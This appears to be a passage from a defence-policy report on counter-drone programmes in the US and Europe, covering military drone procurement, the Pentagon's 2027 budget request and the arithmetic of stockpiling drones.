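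The Mexican border has become a test of the military's role. *Contested Skies* (Fallon, 2026), a CSIS analysis, describes Operation High Eagle, a joint effort with Mexico against cartel drones that put American forces in a law enforcement role. The cartels' use of armed drones inside Mexico is well documented, but claims about the border itself need more care. *Task force says drone threats on US-Mexico border increasingly linked to human* (Vincent, 2026) reports that senior officers connected drones there with people-trafficking but did not specify how they had established the link.

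Spending has started to follow. Perennial Autonomy announced a three-year Pentagon contract worth up to $500 million for AI-driven counter-drone systems, according to UAS Magazine's *JIATF-401 validates next-generation counter-drone technology at Yuma*. The Air Force is adding up to $2 million to its deal with Siskind's company, whose software compares flights over different bases and flags similar ones. The second contract is much smaller, but it addresses the question the Air Force most wants answered, whether an operator is "careless, clueless, or criminal".

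Europe's problem is the number of governments involved. If a drone crosses two countries in half an hour, both need to share information on where it is and agree on who will shoot. European Security & Defence reported in March 2026 that the European Union had not explained which country would be responsible. *Commission publishes the Action Plan on Drone and Counter-Drone Security* (European Commission, 2026) proposes that each member state appoint a national coordinator for drone security. A coordinator could bring police, aviation and defence officials together, but only a national parliament can change who may fire.

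### Europe's drone wall

The EU began planning a "drone wall" along its eastern borders in September 2025 (Höller, 2025, *EU vows haste in ‘drone wall’ plan for eastern borders*). Now officially called the European Drone Defence Initiative, it is designed as a network of sensors that would detect, identify and track drones, so the name "wall" is misleading. The sensors would be connected to whatever weapons each country has, which could include guns, missiles, jammers and lasers. Eastern Flank Watch, a related project led by Finland and Poland, adds ground, naval and air defences along the border with Russia and Belarus.

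| Programme | Target | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Drone Defence Initiative | Initial capacity by the end of 2026, complete by the end of 2027 | EU governments approved a joint drone project, DECODER, in September |
| Eastern Flank Watch | Complete by the end of 2028 | EU governments approved it as a joint project in September |
| Low-cost air defence by five European powers | Production by about February 2027 | In development |
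| NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative | Initial counter-drone capability in 2027 | In preparation |

The EU now looks very unlikely to meet the timetable for the drone initiative given by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Member states had until 29 May 2026 to propose joint projects, and the Commission chose five of the nine proposals in July. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), DECODER involves 26 member states and Eastern Flank Watch 15 countries. Governments approved the five projects on 28 September, three months before the first capacity was due. An alliance of European and Ukrainian drone companies, whose founders include manufacturers that could supply the initiative, had yet to begin its working groups in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-Ukraine drone alliance ramps up efforts to counter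 evolving battlefield threats* (2026).

Most of the money is also still to come. Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission EDPCI C-UAS projects* (2026) reports a plan to spend 3.5 to 5 billion euros on counter-drone systems by 2033, but the EU's defence industry programme has allocated only 325 million euros to all five joint projects. Even if all of that went to counter-drone systems, it would cover less than a tenth of the planned spending. National budgets and the EU's 150 billion euros of defence loans would have to supply most of the rest.

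More money has not always brought equipment sooner. Investment in counter-drone systems in the EU grew sixfold in 2025, but only a third of programmes will deliver by 2030, according to a confidential EU report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026). The report attributes the delays to fragmented procurement and an industry that struggles to keep up with drone technology. A study for the European Parliament (2026) adds that some of the technology is not ready and that countries plan their defence spending on different cycles.

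NATO members announced in July 2026 that they would invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027 (NATO, 2026). The alliance is also setting up a marketplace of systems that it has tested for compatibility. Its initial counter-drone capability on the eastern flank is due in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026).

Some countries are acting before the shared systems are ready. Polish soldiers are training with Merops, an American system that uses interceptor drones, and Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed in February 2026 to develop a low-cost air defence together. Höller (2025) reported in *EU nations boost drone defense, pledge more US weapons for Ukraine* that the same five countries had planned in November 2025 to send counter-drone forces to Finland and Belgium. Belgium is more than a thousand kilometres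 from Russia's mainland, so sensors along the eastern frontier would have done little to protect it.

### Can a border be sealed?

A line of sensors would still give warning and catch many of the single strays that account for most incidents near Ukraine. It would also show where a drone came from, making it harder for a government to deny sending it. It is doubtful that such a line could keep out a determined attacker.

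Suppose 50 crews are spread along a 1,000-kilometre line, one at each site, and each can stop two drones before a wave has passed. If 20 drones cross together on one stretch, they meet a single crew and 18 get through, while the other 49 crews are too far away to help. Staffing every site day and night might take five crews per site, or 250 crews. Ukraine has far denser defences and years of practice, yet hundreds of drones a month still reach their targets there.

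A border defence also goes out of date. Scott Boston, an analyst at the RAND research organisation quoted by Gosselin-Malo, says stored countermeasures lose their value much as stored drones do. The sensors and their network should outlast the interceptors, as long as engineers can keep updating the software.

Twenty drones can also overwhelm the crews at an important site, such as a power station or air base. But a government can put ten crews where a hit would do the most harm, and they can engage drones launched from inside the country as well as from abroad. This leaves everything else with less protection. Towns near the frontier would probably object to a plan that guarded a distant power station first, and governments have political reasons to promise a wall of defences along the frontier even when site defence would save more.

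Dispersing aircraft reduces how much an attacker can gain. If an air force keeps 100 aircraft at five bases, an operation that can reach five bases threatens all of them. If it spreads them evenly over twenty bases, the same operation threatens only 25. But the air force would then have to guard and supply twenty bases, and large bombers can use only some runways. Solid shelters are a simpler defence, because a small drone's charge of about a kilogram does far less damage through a wall than to an aircraft in the open.

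Fast repair can be worth as much as a good defence. If a damaged substation costs the economy $1 million a day and takes 60 days to repair, the loss is $60 million. Spare equipment that cuts the repair to six days saves $54 million, as much as a defence that stops nine attacks in ten would save on average. Spare parts are equally useful after missile strikes, sabotage and storms, so they are worth having even if no drones attack. However, they don't protect people, so a country would still need air defences over its cities.

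Deterrence depends on knowing who was responsible. Eastern Sentry may have discouraged another incursion as large as the one over Poland, but NATO (2026) said the following July that drone incidents on its eastern flank had increased in recent months. This increase is weak evidence that deterrence has failed, because threats do not prevent accidents and the war has put many more drones into the air nearby. A government that publishes where a drone came from can make a deliberate flight harder to deny. It could also agree with its allies in advance how to respond if an armed drone kills someone.

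## How armed forces buy weapons, and which war they are buying for

Europe's counter-drone programmes are late partly because of how governments buy weapons. Ukrainian units can put a new drone into service within weeks, but most defence ministries still buy drones through a process that suits warships and fighter aircraft.

### From requirement to front line

The buying cycle starts when officers write a requirement, which sets out what a weapon must do. The ministry then issues a tender inviting companies to bid, and the winner develops the weapon. Testers check that it is safe and works, factories produce it, and units learn to use it, a stage known as fielding. Requirements discourage the services from buying things they cannot use, tenders hold down prices, and testing keeps faulty weapons away from soldiers.

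But a requirement describes the enemy at the time officers write it, so the buying cycle has to be short compared with the time the enemy takes to change. THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, went under contract in 1992 and reached its first unit in 2008, according to Steckler. Ballistic missiles change slowly, so THAAD was still useful when it arrived, and it now protects American forces in the Middle East. In Ukraine, opponents often counter a new jammer within twelve weeks, so a jammer that took as long as THAAD to arrive would be about 70 rounds of adaptation behind.

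Drone programmes have had the same problem. The US Navy issued an urgent request for a drone helicopter in 2011, cleared the MQ-8C for operations eight years later, in 2019, and decided to give it up in 2024.

American governments have been trying to speed up the procurement cycle since at least 1960, and in 2011 the US Army published a history of these efforts subtitled "An Elusive Goal". The current Pentagon has abolished its formal system for approving requirements and put each family of weapons under one executive. Steckler expects decisions to come faster, but he warns that companies may be less certain what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, leaving fewer people to do the work. Putting one office in charge is not enough by itself. The F-35 fighter has had a single joint office since 2001, yet the programme has run more than a decade late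 and $250 billion over its expected cost.

### Replicator and LUCAS

Two recent American programmes tried to buy weapons faster, with very different results. The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost roughly $100,000 each, about the price of 200 basic FPV drones.

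Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, had given the programme no budget of its own because she wanted to avoid creating another bureaucracy. The money therefore came from the armed services, and Replicator had to use their existing contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft, and some may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

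Replicator also neglected the last stages of the cycle. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because limited testing had left it unprepared for the jamming there. American units received their new systems without guidance on how to fight with them. Even if all the thousands of promised systems had arrived on time, many might have stayed in storage.

LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, went much better. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have had as few as fifteen employees when it won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Horowitz and Kahn say its procurement took eighteen months, which presumably includes work before the contract.

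The United States avoided much of the usual delay with LUCAS by copying the Shahed. Officers had little need to debate the requirement, because Russia and Iran had already shown what such a drone could do. Like the Shahed, LUCAS was easy to field. The drawback of copying was that Russia was already moving to jet-powered versions by the time American forces were using LUCAS.

LUCAS is better evidence that armed forces can buy drones quickly than that they can buy them in large numbers. If it costs about the same as a Shahed, $30 million would buy 600 to 1,500 drones, even with nothing spent on development. Russia hopes to build about that many Gerans a day.

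### Buying by competition

Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's main programme for small attack drones, replaces one long tender with a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the companies' drones, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. The programme began with more than $1 billion in contracts on offer. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with Britain's Skycutter, won the first round in early 2026 with a fibre-guided drone that scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones from that round's contractors.

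The field was much stronger by the second round. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports that 49 companies brought 79 different systems to the qualifying event in June. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators then flew 1,858 sorties with drones from 19 companies. All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first round had managed 10 kilometres. Skycutter, whose Ukrainian partner had won so easily, came fourth in the long-range category. Officials said the new drones were also cheaper and relied more on American suppliers.

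The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round, for a total of 90,000, and more than 200,000 by 2027. Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day, according to Steckler, so 200,000 would last it about 22 days. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has spoken of buying millions in later years.

The rounds are about six months apart, which is too slow for changes of radio frequency, so crews will have to make those themselves. It is fast enough for larger changes such as fibre guidance, which gave Russia an advantage for about 18 months. However, the competitions test performance on a range, and the Switchblade's record shows that a drone can arrive quickly and still fail against enemy jamming.

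### What the Pentagon wants to spend

The Pentagon requested about $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that $75 billion of this is for drones and defences against them. Most of that would go to the Defense Autonomous Working Group, a small office whose budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

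The table compares that sum with the older kinds of weapon, using figures from the Department of Defense (2026). The figure for crewed aircraft is the total for all aircraft, $102.2 billion, minus $5.8 billion for the main uncrewed models.

| Category | Request for 2027 | Share of total request |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | about $96bn | 6.6% |
| Ships and other maritime systems | $87bn | 6.0% |
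| Drones and counter-drone systems | $75bn | 5.2% |
| Tanks, other vehicles and ground equipment | $17bn | 1.2% |

Horowitz and Kahn had found that the United States was spending less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding cheap precise weapons, so the request would be a very large change. But the comparison overstates spending on drones relative to the other rows, because the drone figure includes logistics and training while the others cover only development and purchases. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the drone figure. Only $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, about as much as the request for ground equipment. Another $13.5 billion would pay for moving and supplying them, $4.5 billion for software that lets them work together, and $4.3 billion for training and personnel.

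The remaining $14.4 billion is for defence against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reports a further $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems. Adding that to the working group's budget gives Bloomberg Government's total of $75 billion, so it probably does not overlap with the $14.4 billion. If so, nearly half of the $75 billion would go on stopping drones.

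Congress may not provide the $53.6 billion the Pentagon wants for drones. The whole sum is in a one-time request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Less than a tenth of the money for ships and roughly a seventh of the money for aircraft depends on the same bill. If it failed, the ship and aircraft programmes would keep most of their money, but the Pentagon would have to fund drones from elsewhere. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would then have to decide how many "exquisite" weapons, meaning very capable and expensive ones, to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

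In mid-October, Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation, which he called a one-time investment. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. But the budget documents put the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request too, so the two requests probably cover much of the same money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises paying for weapons with one-time money. Companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, and one-time money gives them little reason to expect any. The money has also been slow to reach them: almost a year after Congress passed its 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. The committee recommended adding about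 $92 billion to the regular budget for several priorities, including drones and counter-drone systems.

The objection is especially strong for attritable weapons, because an army uses up its drones or has to replace them within a few years, while a ship serves for decades. One-time money would suit ships or drone factories better than drones, but the Pentagon has requested most of its ship money through the annual budget.

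Some older programmes already face cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters and the E-7A radar aircraft. Spending on the Black Hawk would fall from $1.1 billion to $74 million.

### Europe's high-low mix

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommends a "high-low" mix, in which a few very capable platforms work alongside many cheaper ones. For the British Army it proposes 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable uncrewed ones, and 40 per cent consumables such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. An army could meet this ratio and still spend most of its money on crewed vehicles, because one modern tank costs as much as thousands of FPV drones.

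The review also sets targets for the ministry to sign contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology, and to spend at least a tenth of its equipment procurement budget on new technologies. Three months would roughly match the pace of jamming and counter-jamming in Ukraine, but production and training come after the contract is signed.

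Germany began to buy attack drones in large numbers in early 2026, when its parliament approved first orders worth roughly half a billion euros in total from two young companies, Helsing and Stark. European countries have also started to build Ukrainian designs. Britain agreed in 2025 to produce a Ukrainian interceptor drone, and a German-Ukrainian joint venture near Munich plans to make up to 10,000 drones a year. That is little more than Ukraine uses in a day, but the venture's drones are reusable, so they should last longer.

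Joint production gives a European buyer a design that crews have tried in combat, and it gives Ukraine factories that Russia is much less likely to bomb. The EU's 150 billion euros of defence loans encourage joint production by treating Ukrainian components as European. Parts from most other countries can make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's cost, which should also push manufacturers away from Chinese suppliers.

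European spending is still modest beside the American request. NATO's plan for counter-drone defence comes to about $8 billion a year, while the Pentagon asked for about $35 billion in 2027 alone. Oren (2026) argues in *Europe’s Rearmament May Be Missing the Lessons of Ukraine* that Europeans should worry less about how many drones they buy than about whether their factories and ministries can respond when the battlefield changes. Ukraine, for example, had the capacity to build more than 8 million FPV drones a year by January 2026, but it built that capacity during a war, when the front needed every drone. A European government would have to pay for factories that it hopes never to use fully.

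### Preparing for the last war

Critics often accuse armed forces of preparing for the last war, and the American budget partly supports that charge. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". The Pentagon has requested $1.8 billion to prepare a new class of battleship, despite the damage that Ukraine's drone boats and missiles have done to Russia's fleet. The US Navy expects the battleship to carry lasers that would make shooting down drones cheaper. But Hughes's salvo equation is an argument against putting so much firepower in one hull, since a few hits could disable all of it.

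The case for other heavy platforms is much stronger, because they take so long to replace. The United States wants 2,456 F-35s. Building that many would take 29 years at the 85 a year in the 2027 request, or 52 years at the 47 it funded for 2026. The US Army stopped building new Abrams tanks in 1994 and has been upgrading old ones since. A country that gave up its fighters or tanks could not replace them during a war. Drone output can grow much faster, as Ukraine's did.

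Old platforms can also meet threats that nobody planned for, as Ukraine's F-16s did when Russia's drones became too fast for Ukraine's interceptors. This is a good reason to keep a core of heavy forces and the industry that equips them, but it does not show how many a country needs or justify leaving them without protection against drones.

Buying a large stock of today's drones would also mean preparing for the last war. A government that stockpiled radio-controlled FPV drones in 2023 would have owned weapons that jammers defeated most of the time by 2025. Many of Ukraine's interceptors similarly lost their value when Russia switched to jet-powered drones.

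Planners also have to consider where the next war would be fought. Most FPV drones fly a few tens of kilometres at most, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. The drones could help Taiwanese troops defend a beach but do little to stop an invasion fleet in the middle of the strait. American forces would have to cross the Pacific before they could use FPV drones, and Guam, their main base in the region, is roughly 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Ships, submarines and aircraft would therefore matter much more in a war over Taiwan than they have in Ukraine.

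Precise mass would still be useful there, but the weapons would need a longer range. The Pentagon is buying a low-cost cruise missile that flies more than 500 nautical miles (about 930 kilometres) with a 100-pound warhead. The first 1,000 cost $335,000 each, and the manufacturers must start delivering within eight months of the production contract. A small missile designed to hit moving ships would cost about $440,000. Both cost far more than a Shahed but much less than the missiles they supplement. A European army facing Russia would have more use for FPV drones, because the fighting would be on land, with the two armies close together.

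### How many drones to store

A country going to war has to rely on its stock of drones until its factories make enough to meet its needs. If it used 9,000 a day, as Ukraine does, and its factories delivered none for the first six months, it would need a stock of 1.62 million (9,000 × 180). If output instead rose steadily from zero to 9,000 a day over those six months, the factories would supply half of that and the country would need a stock of 810,000.

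A smaller country could base a first estimate of its drone needs on the length of its front. Ukraine's is about 1,200 kilometres long, so 9,000 drones a day works out to 7.5 per kilometre. A country defending 300 kilometres at the same rate would use 2,250 a day and need up to 405,000 in stock.

At the Ukrainian price of $500 each, 1.62 million drones would cost $810 million. American and European firms charge about ten times as much, so the same number from them would cost about $8.1 billion. That is about half of what the Pentagon wants to spend on uncrewed systems in 2027, and the drones might be out of date before a war began.

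A ministry can reduce the problem by paying companies to keep factories ready, which shortens the wait for new drones, or by buying drones with common parts and software that its own technicians can update. The table compares these options at $5,000 a drone. For illustration, it assumes that a finished drone becomes obsolete after two years and that technicians can modernise an updatable one for $1,000 by changing its radio, camera and software.

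| Approach | Opening stock | First purchase | Yearly cost of keeping stock current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed drones, factories ready in six months | 1.62 million | $8.1bn | $4.05bn |
| Updatable drones, factories ready in six months | 1.62 million | $8.1bn | $0.81bn |
| Sealed drones, factories ready in two months | 540,000 | $2.7bn | $1.35bn plus standby payments |
| Updatable drones, factories ready in two months | 540,000 | $2.7bn | $0.27bn plus standby payments |

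Keeping factories ready would save $5.4 billion on the first purchase, whether the drones are sealed or updatable. With sealed drones, it would also save $2.7 billion a year, so a ministry could pay companies up to that much annually and still save money overall. With updatable drones, the yearly saving falls to $540 million, so a ministry that insists on updatable designs has less reason to pay for standby capacity.

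American programmes are already separating the parts that change quickly from those that do not. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reports that two companies are building the Air Force's drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters, while six others compete to write the autonomy software. The Air Force could then change the software and keep the aircraft. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, describes low-cost payloads that companies are designing to fit any drone. A common payload can stay in use through several models of airframe, but the Pentagon has to settle on the connections early and persuade every manufacturer to use them.

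Standby capacity can fail too. Factories cannot build drones without motors, most of which now come from China. The Pentagon's one-time request therefore includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including the rare earths used in motors, and some of its industrial-base funding would go to batteries. The request also includes $148 million for Warstopper, a programme that pays to preserve industrial capacity so that production can rise faster in a crisis. Warstopper covers many kinds of supplies, and the sum is small next to the $2.7 billion a year that ready factories could save in the example. Idle factories also lose skilled workers, so a ministry would have to keep ordering some drones every year.

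Long contracts would encourage companies to build that capacity, and the Pentagon wants seven-year agreements for its low-cost missiles. The Senate committee supports such contracts for mature designs but warns that they tie up money the Pentagon may need for something unforeseen. Drone Dominance can change models every six months, but a company that wins one round may lose the next, so building a large factory is risky. A ministry could guarantee the total number of drones it will buy each year and let companies compete over the model. It would then take on some of the manufacturers' risk without committing itself to a design.

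Training can use up some of the stock before it goes out of date. If 5,000 pilots each flew 50 drones a year in practice, they would use 250,000, about 15 per cent of the 1.62 million. The ministry could replace those with newer models, and the pilots would gain experience.

The right balance also depends on geography. Poland could receive new drones by road and rail from factories elsewhere in Europe, so standby capacity would be very useful to it. A Chinese blockade could cut Taiwan off from foreign factories on the first day of a war, and its own factories would be within range of Chinese missiles. Taiwan would therefore need to stockpile far more finished drones and spare parts, even though some would go out of date.
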